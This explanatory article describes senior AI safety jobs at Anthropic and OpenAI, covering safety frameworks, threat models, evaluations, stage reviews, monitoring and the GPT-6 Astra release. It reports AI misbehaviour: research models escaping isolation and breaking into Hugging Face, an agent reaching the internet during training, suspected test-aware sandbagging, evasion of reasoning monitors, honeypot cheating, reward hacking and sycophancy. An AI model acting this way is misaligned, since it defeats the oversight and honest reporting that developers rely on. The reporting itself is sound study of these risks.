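# Senior AI safety roles inside AI developers: what the jobs involve and how much power they carry

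## The jobs, the people who hold them and where they sit

Companies that build the most capable AI systems employ senior staff to keep those systems from doing serious harm. Their titles include head of safety systems, head of preparedness and responsible scaling officer. Here, "safety lead" means the person in charge, whatever their title. Safety leads write the company's safety rules, judge how dangerous a new model is, set policy for the staff and advise executives and the board. Their formal power varies a good deal between companies. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one officer and the chief executive must both approve certain decisions. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, safety staff make recommendations and the leadership decides.

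These people work on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability when a company builds them. A frontier model from three years ago is unremarkable by today's standards.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions, carry out long tasks and refuse dangerous requests. Teams test successive versions during training. When a version works well enough, the company's own employees begin to use it, often for programming and for research on the next model. This is called internal deployment, and it can start long before anyone outside the company has seen the model. The developer releases the model last, often in stages. Observer (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos, then its most advanced model, from the public because it could find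 and exploit software vulnerabilities, while giving more than 50 organisations access so they could strengthen their defences.

The gap between internal use and release can be wide. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had developed but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). General release is the final step, so pausing it does not by itself stop a company from training a model or using it in-house.

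Some of the risk from AI systems arises inside the company developing them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) discusses AI systems that could commit sabotage, and attributes the near-term danger mostly to systems that AI companies themselves use heavily. Such a system might have the opportunity to interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to decide whether it is safe. A safety lead who first hears of a model only weeks before its launch has therefore missed a large part of the job.

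### Frameworks and system cards

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. The framework relies on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The company promises to filter such models' inputs and outputs, control access to them, continually try to break its own defences, and protect the models from theft.

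Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), OpenAI, with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the laws built on these frameworks.

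"Rules" slightly overstates how binding the policy is, though. The original Anthropic policy, as GovAI recounts, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The new version has fewer fixed triggers for action and leaves more to the judgement of the people who apply it.

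The threshold for automated research shows how much judgement is involved. Under version 3.4, a model crosses it if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. A test score alone can't settle either condition. In February 2026, under an earlier version of this threshold, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

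The public sees the results of this work mainly in system cards, the reports developers publish with their models to describe the tests they ran, the risks they found and the safeguards they applied. Each card covers one model, or a few released together. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report on its models as a group, including some it uses only internally, which system cards may not cover. In these reports it must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The first under its rewritten policy appeared in February 2026, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, by SiliconANGLE's count.

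### One label, several jobs

Newspapers tend to call anyone senior in this area a "head of safety", a label that covers at least seven jobs with different knowledge and power.

The head of safety systems at OpenAI has a largely engineering job, running the teams that make models behave acceptably and check that they do. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that when Johannes Heidecke held the post, his work covered model alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), reward systems that use written rules to score a model's answers during training, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

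A head of preparedness deals with the worst cases: whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into critical computer systems, and what the company's framework requires if it could. OpenAI treats this as a separate post. Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, for the technology site Engadget, that somebody still held it in July 2026. The job overlaps with safety systems, since Heidecke's remit also included preparedness evaluations.

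Heads of alignment research are less involved in individual launches. They study why models come to pursue the wrong goals, how to detect this and how to train it away. Jan Leike has led alignment science at Anthropic since 2024. He previously co-led a team at OpenAI on the control of AI systems more capable than people. Observer also lists Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah in a related post, as head of research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A research lead may understand a model's failings better than anyone else in the company but have no vote on its release.

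Anthropic's responsible scaling policy creates the post of responsible scaling officer (RSO) and makes its holder responsible for carrying the policy out, which includes approving relevant development and deployment decisions. The job need not be full-time. Both people whom Anthropic has publicly named as RSO were co-founders who held another executive post at the same time.

Heads of safeguards manage the protections around a model in use. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 are a fair example of these protections. They include access rules that vary by customer, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for patterns of abuse, and a procedure for closing gaps when someone gets around the other protections. Much of this work begins at release and continues as long as the model is in use.

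"Policy" can mean an AI company's internal rules, but a head of policy generally deals with governments, legislation and the public debate. Someone in that job can influence what the company asks of legislators without having any part in the decision to launch a model. Observer described Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, as head of policy in April 2026. By November he was director of public benefit and ran The Anthropic Institute, which studies the economic and social effects of advanced AI, its governance and its risks, according to Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026).

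The last role is the responsible-AI executive at a large technology company, who sets standards for the AI in its office software, search, advertising and cloud services. Fairness, privacy and legal compliance take up much of the agenda, and frontier models are one item among many. The title sounds grander than "head of preparedness", but the executive may be further than a head of preparedness from the training of the company's most dangerous model.

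You can't tell from these titles where a decision gets made. Claude Mythos was probably the most sensitive release Anthropic had yet handled, and neither of the two people running it day to day had a safety title. Observer credits its "controlled rollout and governance" to Mike Krieger and Ben Mann, who lead Anthropic Labs, a unit for experimental products. Mann has worked on alignment, but Krieger was previously the company's chief product officer.

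### Who holds the posts

Coverage of David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how easily safety job titles get confused. Sputnik's *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026) called him head of safety in its headline but head of the safety systems transparency team in its summary. Mint's article contradicted itself by describing him as the leader of the Safety Systems team, promoted to that position in 2024, and also listing Heidecke as head of safety systems among the year's other departures.

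Robinson ran safety transparency at OpenAI. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay he published in The Atlantic after leaving, in which he says he led the writing of the safety reports that came out with each major launch. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, a Romanian news article, reports that he also oversaw the Preparedness Framework. His post was senior and gave him a close view of how OpenAI tested its models, so his criticism of the company deserves weight. But he did not run the safety systems organisation, which Heidecke led from 2024, when he succeeded Lilian Weng, until July 2026. Saachi Jain then took over as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor.

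Jain reports to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Glaese received that title the same month, when OpenAI put its safety and research teams under a single leader.

It is surprisingly hard to confirm who Anthropic's RSO is, given how much formal authority the post carries. The company's October 2024 announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, said that Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer, was taking over as RSO from Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer. Observer still listed Kaplan as RSO in April 2026. In November Expansión described him as chief science officer, with responsibilities that include evaluating models and reducing risk. The governance section of the July 2026 policy sets out the RSO's duties at length but doesn't name the RSO, so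 the two-year-old announcement is still the strongest evidence that Kaplan holds the post.

The table sets the posts at the two companies side by side. A dash means that the source for the row names no superior.

| Company and post | Holder | Superior | Formal power | Source for the holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, vice president of research and safety | Mia Glaese | – | Authority over the safety and research teams | PYMNTS, July 2026 |
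| OpenAI, head of safety systems | Saachi Jain (interim) | Mia Glaese | Runs the safety systems teams; recommendations on risk go to the leadership through a staff body, the Safety Advisory Group | Stan, July 2026 |
| Anthropic, responsible scaling officer | Jared Kaplan, as of the 2024 announcement | – | Approves risk reports, and the deployment or development plans that follow from them, jointly with the chief executive | *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, October 2024 |
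| Anthropic, alignment science lead | Jan Leike | – | Leads research; no approval role under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Observer, April 2026 |
| Anthropic, director of public benefit | Jack Clark | – | Heads The Anthropic Institute; no approval role under the Responsible Scaling Policy | Expansión, November 2026 |

The dashes stand for the information an outsider would most want, but Anthropic's policy offers one clue about the RSO's standing. Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, the recipients must include a board member. The drafters apparently expected some executives to report to the RSO, and expected the RSO to have enough power to need oversight.

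### What the job should be

People who think these posts matter disagree about what they are for. Some want the safety lead to run research and engineering, because they think only those who build a model can make it safe. Others want an officer who must approve each training run, internal deployment or release before it goes ahead. A more modest view, closer to OpenAI's arrangement, is that safety leads should advise, executives decide and boards oversee. Others would not rely on any single post, however strong, and want several independent controls inside and outside the company. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November 2026, when it announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as embedded assessors. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by the American radio network NPR carried by Boise State Public Radio,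 quotes safety researchers who objected that the assessors' access was far too narrow.

The disagreement is over who prevails when safety advice conflicts with a launch, whether it matters who the safety lead reports to, and whether the lead can speak freely, including to people outside the company.

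## The daily work: assessing the risk of a model from training to release

Someone at an AI developer has to find out how dangerous a model is and record the findings in a form that other people can act on. OpenAI described this work in some detail in December 2025, when it advertised for a new head of preparedness. The advertisement, *Head of Preparedness*, offered a base salary of $555,000 plus equity.

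### The job OpenAI advertised

The new head would design tests for dangerous capabilities, work out how those capabilities could lead to harm, oversee the safeguards and revise the Preparedness Framework as new risks appeared. They would also interpret test results and make sure launch decisions took them into account. The advertisement doesn't list any power to approve or block a launch.

OpenAI wanted its new head of preparedness to have deep technical expertise, experience of running rigorous evaluations and comfort with high-stakes judgements under uncertainty. Experience in biosecurity or cybersecurity was only "nice to have", so the company apparently expected the person to rely on specialists for two of the three kinds of risk its framework tracks. The third is a model's ability to speed up AI research. Candidates also had to deliver good work "on tight timelines", and Sam Altman,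 OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it would be "a stressful job" (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). OpenAI had moved the previous head, Aleksander Madry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024.

The advertisement gives no timetable, and a launch or an incident can presumably take up a whole week. The head spends some of the time managing people. The head's team is small and relies on research, engineering, product and policy enforcement staff who mostly report to someone else, so managing must involve a lot of persuasion. Specialists on the team do some of this. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, which advertises one such post at $325,000 plus equity, describes someone who works out how severe harms could come about and explains to colleagues why an expensive safeguard is worth having.

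Writing probably takes more time than an outsider would guess. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November 2026, including system card updates, a report on protections for teenagers and an account of how the company detects misbehaving models. Preparedness staff presumably wrote only some of these, but the documents they contribute to can be long. Their chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) starts on page 71. Staff may also have to describe the same risk twice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU AI Act, may define catastrophic risk differently from the Preparedness Framework, in which case staff can't always copy a finding from one document into the other.

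Much of the rest of the work is reviewing results and settling the terms of a launch. This work follows a fairly regular order unless an incident interrupts it.

### From threat model to recommendation

An assessment begins with a threat model, which describes who could do serious harm with a model, what steps they would take, and which of those steps the model would make easier. The threat model determines what to test, so if it is wrong, the tests will measure the wrong things. For example, if people trying to make a biological weapon usually fail at the lab work, a model that explains the theory well adds little risk, and the tests should concentrate on lab work.

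Some threat models involve no attacker. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, it considered the danger that a model might sabotage the research behind later safety decisions, a danger Anthropic's policy also raises. The AI commentator thezvi quotes the passage in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and calls these the threats he cares about most.

Next, staff choose the tests. They can rarely test the harm itself, so they look for tasks that resemble the difficult steps in causing it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate biological tests for the company's High threshold and for Critical, the level above it. For AI research, OpenAI had the models diagnose its own failed experiments, write faster programs for its chips and speed up the training of a small language model. A model could do well at all of these and still be a poor researcher,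 or do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as recognising the test and holding back.

Testers often run these tests with some protections switched off or loosened, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. They then have to interpret the results, which may conflict. OpenAI's own biological tests found little change between GPT-6 Astra, its previous flagship, and GPT-6.2 Astra. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two leading experts thought the new model was weak at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being evaluated and underperformed. That is possible, since OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in the new model, but tests of different skills could easily produce the same spread. Averaging these results would be a mistake, so a safety lead has to decide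 which test comes closest to the harm in the threat model and defend that choice.

Safeguards need their own tests, in which staff, or outsiders working for them, try to get dangerous help out of the protected model. An attempt to get around a model's refusals is called a jailbreak. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than before in some respects, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the models would refuse. This testing is the most immediately useful part of an assessment because a bad result leads to a repair.

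The decision depends on the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. For one kind of misuse, this is roughly the number of people who try, multiplied by the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, the extra chance of success the model then provides, and the harm if the attempt succeeds. Testing gives rough estimates of the two probabilities. Nobody has good figures for the number of people who will try, and the harm could be almost any size. OpenAI's threat modeller estimates the remaining risk with the company's biology and cybersecurity leads, and the result is inevitably partly a judgement.

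The findings then go into a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report, which covers the design of the protections and the evidence that they work. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of senior staff, reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it must also do so during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Because the requirement is to minimize risks "sufficiently", staff have to estimate how much risk remains and argue about whether it is small enough.

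A recommendation can come with conditions, such as who gets access, what the model refuses and how closely the company monitors its use. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group it had approved separately.

### What a biology trial can and cannot settle

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory. Some of the 153 participants worked with AI models from mid-2025, and the others worked without them. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the other group.

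The novices with AI succeeded slightly less often than those without it, but very few people in either group succeeded. If the groups were as equal in size as possible, four out of 77 succeeded with AI and five out of 76 without it. Even if ten of the 77 had succeeded, about twice the rate of the other group, the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Hong and colleagues also estimated how much AI improved success at a single task. Their central estimate was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have cut a novice's success by about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This matters more than it first appears to, because a harmful project usually takes several tasks in a row, and the effects compound. If three independent tasks each became 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as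 likely. If we use the ends of the interval instead, the result for the sequence is anything from 0.4 times to 18 times. (This assumes that success was unlikely enough to begin with for such a rise to be possible.)

A safety lead can conclude from the trial that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the novices failed even with AI. A tenfold gain on a typical task also looks very unlikely. But the models may still have helped somewhat, and the trial provides little evidence about newer models or people who already have some laboratory training. The results were published several months after the models were released, so a company that waited for a similar trial of each new model might well get the results after releasing the next one.

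The same trial result can lead to different decisions depending on the burden of proof. Suppose the company's threshold is a doubling of a novice's success at a task, a figure invented for this example. If staff must show that a model has crossed the threshold before they act, the trial gives them no reason to act, because the lower end of the interval is far below two. If they must rule out that the model has crossed it, they have to add safeguards, because the upper end is above two.

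This turns "we cannot rule it out" from an admission of ignorance into a rule for making decisions. The justification is that leaving out safeguards a model needs is much worse than adding safeguards it doesn't need. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is over the line, and that the resulting harm would be a hundred times as great as the burden of the safeguards. The expected harm from leaving them out is then five times the burden of adding them, provided they work.

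A serious drawback of the rule is that poor evidence triggers it as readily as real danger does. A trial with thirty participants would probably have produced a wider interval, and so a stronger case for caution. A company that applied the rule everywhere would restrict harmless models, and its staff might stop taking the warnings seriously. Staff also have a lot of discretion over what counts as ruling something out. The rule seems most defensible as a temporary measure while people run better tests.

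### Reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both itself and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The SAG may examine the decisions at each stage, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

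OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The table, based on the account in 日本時事新聞, shows how the weight OpenAI gives each one changes from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment, and of how easily staff can monitor the model, before wider use by employees |
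| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Further safety tests and automated attacks before release; outside testing of the most capable models; a review of alerts from internal use |
| External deployment | The tasks and systems of a large and varied public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation after the event | Searches for misuse across accounts; investigation of failures |

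Press coverage concentrates on the last row, but the move from research to internal deployment may deserve more attention. OpenAI regards it as a major change in risk. Until then, the company relies on isolation because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Afterwards, the model can reach the systems OpenAI uses to build its successors, and much of the isolation is gone. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, similarly warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them.

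The review before internal deployment includes tests for specific failures, such as trying to bypass security restrictions. Staff also replay records of real programming work inside the company to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI then gives the internal version the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as the public one.

OpenAI has begun to argue that training needs written justification too. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grading system scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to cheat the grader, and a highly capable one may do so by breaking into a computer system.

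Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. A safety case for a training run might claim that the run will not cause serious harm outside the company, and then give reasons to believe it. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring, and each could supply one reason. The first would be that the model has little tendency to do harm, because staff have removed tasks that reward cheating. The second would be that a model that did misbehave could not get out, because OpenAI has used its own models to attack the containment and has closed the gaps they found. The third would be that if a model got out anyway, a live monitor would alert someone on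 call and pause the run, and nobody could alter the records afterwards.

These protections are more reassuring if they fail independently. If each one failed independently one time in ten, all three would fail together one time in a thousand. If a single weakness could defeat all three, they would fail together closer to one time in ten. There is some reason to worry about a shared weakness, because a model that recognises tests can look better aligned than it is, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. The guidelines partly cover this problem by calling for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work must stop.

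OpenAI calls the safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI may not be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's working procedure is therefore still the stage reviews, with full safety cases as a goal.

### Alerts and incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI research models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened its monitoring afterwards. Until then it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and had left unmonitored some other work in which its models used tools.

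OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the new monitoring system. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

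This is the same "cannot rule it out" rule, applied under time pressure. The burden of proof matters a great deal when an alert arrives at two in the morning, because the easiest choice would be to let an expensive training run continue until somebody understands the alert. Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

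An incident on 20 September tested the system. An agent in a training exercise found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If the alert had the highest priority, that was far longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI has since set up a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That should help, but it doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the instruction.

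Staff also write reports after incidents. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was also introducing an internal process for raising safety issues. Any employee can propose an incident for publication. If people disagree about whether to disclose it, the SAG, which also advises on launches, decides.

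### GPT-6 Astra: from a warning to a restricted release

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest public example of the whole process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this view only the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion.

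A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also does so if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. In early August OpenAI had not established that Astra could do either. It nevertheless paused any internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent and increased its testing of safeguards. It also said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

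OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also gave the July incident as a reason, so the pauses cannot be credited to the Astra assessment alone. The largest run restarted on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place.

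Meanwhile, staff were trying to replace "cannot rule out" with a finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability, and OpenAI was also worried that Astra had come across the answers in training. So staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra's knowledge stopped at the end of April, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*, so it was unlikely to have memorised them. It did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

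Experts also directed the model against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. That conclusion seems reasonable, but it required judgement. The first part of the definition requires success against "many" systems, and the published examples cover only a small number, so somebody had to decide that the evidence was enough. Given the harm a wrong answer could cause, erring on the side of caution is easy to defend.

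The designation established how dangerous Astra was without its safeguards. The release decision depended on how well those safeguards worked, and OpenAI had to assess them against both malicious users and a model that might act without permission.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But a malicious user can keep trying, so no safety lead could recommend release on the refusal rate alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and investigations of suspicious accounts.

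To test for unauthorised action, staff set up honeypots, which are tempting targets placed where a model could cheat instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The strength of that result depends on the number of tests. If there were 300, a true rate of around 1% would still be compatible with seeing no attempts. The result is also weaker if Astra could tell it was being tested, and thezvi describes it as already highly aware of evaluations. The tests are good evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor under these conditions, but weaker evidence of what it would do in the millions of real tasks that follow a launch.

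Based on this, OpenAI stated that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the standard its framework sets for release. The company signed its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September as OpenAI and left the SAG's recommendation out of all three. So the public can see the tests and the conclusion, but not who on the safety staff had doubts or whether the leadership changed anything.

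OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the release date of 3 September, describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI released it first to a limited set of organisations, then over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. The general version helps with defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests, including those for a demonstration attack. A small group of testers got access to the advanced cybersecurity functions, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders later.

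Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake ordinary users' legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work was unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action before the model could continue, while for developers who connect to the model through their own software, the task would end. OpenAI expected to relax some of these restrictions as it adjusted the safeguards. Safety staff must then judge how far to relax them, since changes that remove false alarms may also let real misuse through.

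The paperwork also continued after the launch. OpenAI (2026) revised Astra's system card on 22 September, after updating some of the alignment tests and running the new versions on the model. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents it had built on the same model.

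## The view that safety leads should run research and engineering

People who want safety leads to run research and engineering think a model's behaviour depends on its training, tests and safeguards, so the people who build those have far more influence over safety than anyone who reviews the finished product. For example, GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks. Safety reviewers could measure that improvement, but producing it required changes to how OpenAI built the model.

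### The case for putting safety inside research

The argument begins with the claim that alignment is an unsolved technical problem, which OpenAI's leaders accept. Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same main title, summarises one of Pachocki's points as the claim that alignment is the core problem of AI research. Sam Altman has also said "We have not solved alignment", according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Altman doesn't expect anyone to solve it once and move on, because the values that AI systems should follow will need more work as the systems improve.

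If that is right, a safety lead without technical authority can report that a model misbehaves but has to ask somebody else to fix it. When Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under a research executive in July 2026, he told staff in a memo that the company was training models faster and releasing them after shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Maxwell Zeff, who reported the memo for Wired, also quotes Chen as saying publicly that safety needs "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

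Shorter release cycles make late discoveries more disruptive. Suppose a fault takes six weeks to fix by retraining. That is about a quarter of a six-month cycle but more than two thirds of a two-month one, so the shorter cycle creates much more pressure to add a filter and launch anyway. A safety researcher who had helped design the training might have prevented the fault with a few meetings' work.

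Chen is hardly neutral, since the reorganisation put safety under his own department. Pachocki's essay also supports a conclusion that fits the research view less well. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes his belief that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common. If developers need to slow down, somebody must have the authority to make them do so, and research skill doesn't confer that authority.

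### What a head of alignment does

A head of alignment needs a description of how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its description a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. The constitution mostly explains the values and judgement Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it includes a few absolute prohibitions. The Model Spec is closer to a rulebook with worked examples. It also ranks instructions to determine which ones a model should follow when OpenAI, a business using the model and an individual user want different things. OpenAI published an updated version on 29 October 2026.

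A constitution or Model Spec governs how the model itself behaves, including in ordinary conversations, while a frontier safety framework governs what the company does once a model becomes dangerous.

The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them to please them, shows how much work it takes to get a model to follow a written instruction. Under the rule, a user's stated opinion shouldn't change the facts in an answer. If someone asks whether a business plan is sound and mentions that they have already quit their job, the model can be tactful, but it should still point out the shortfall in the budget.

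Even writing the rule takes some care. The drafters have to decide whether a model may open with praise, and whether it should repeat an objection the user has heard twice and dismissed. If they make the rule too strict, the model will argue with everybody.

Staff then train the model to follow the rule. They can collect questions that tend to elicit flattery, have people or another model grade the answers against the rule, and reinforce the answers that score well. But training usually also rewards other things, including being helpful and pleasing users, and these can conflict with the rule.

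An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. A grader applying the rule scores the honest answer 1 and the flattering answer 0. Users prefer flattery, so they rate the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Let *w* be the weight on users' ratings and 1 − *w* the weight on the rule. The honest answer's total score is then 1 − 0.6*w*, and the flattering answer's is 0.9*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* is greater than two thirds. An engineer who raises the weight on user ratings, perhaps for good commercial reasons, can therefore make the rule ineffective without deleting it.

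OpenAI made a mistake of roughly this kind in April 2025. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

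The rule is fairly easy to test. Staff can ask a model a thousand factual questions twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the opinion changes the answer. In April 2025, the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches did not include one like this. The update did well in general tests, and users who tried it liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

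The episode supports the research view, because the fault lay in the design of the rewards, and someone working on that design had the best chance of preventing it. But it also supports the view's opponents, because the testers noticed something wrong before the launch, which went ahead despite their doubts.

A head of alignment needs a research agenda as well as a list of repairs, because a model that passes its tests may still misbehave in use. David Robinson, the former head of safety transparency at OpenAI, fears that models may recognise alignment tests, behave well during them and then act quite differently in real use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. One useful study of sycophancy would test whether a model that has learned not to flatter people about facts also admits that its own code has failed. The answer may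 not help with the next launch, and the head has to decide how many researchers to assign to it.

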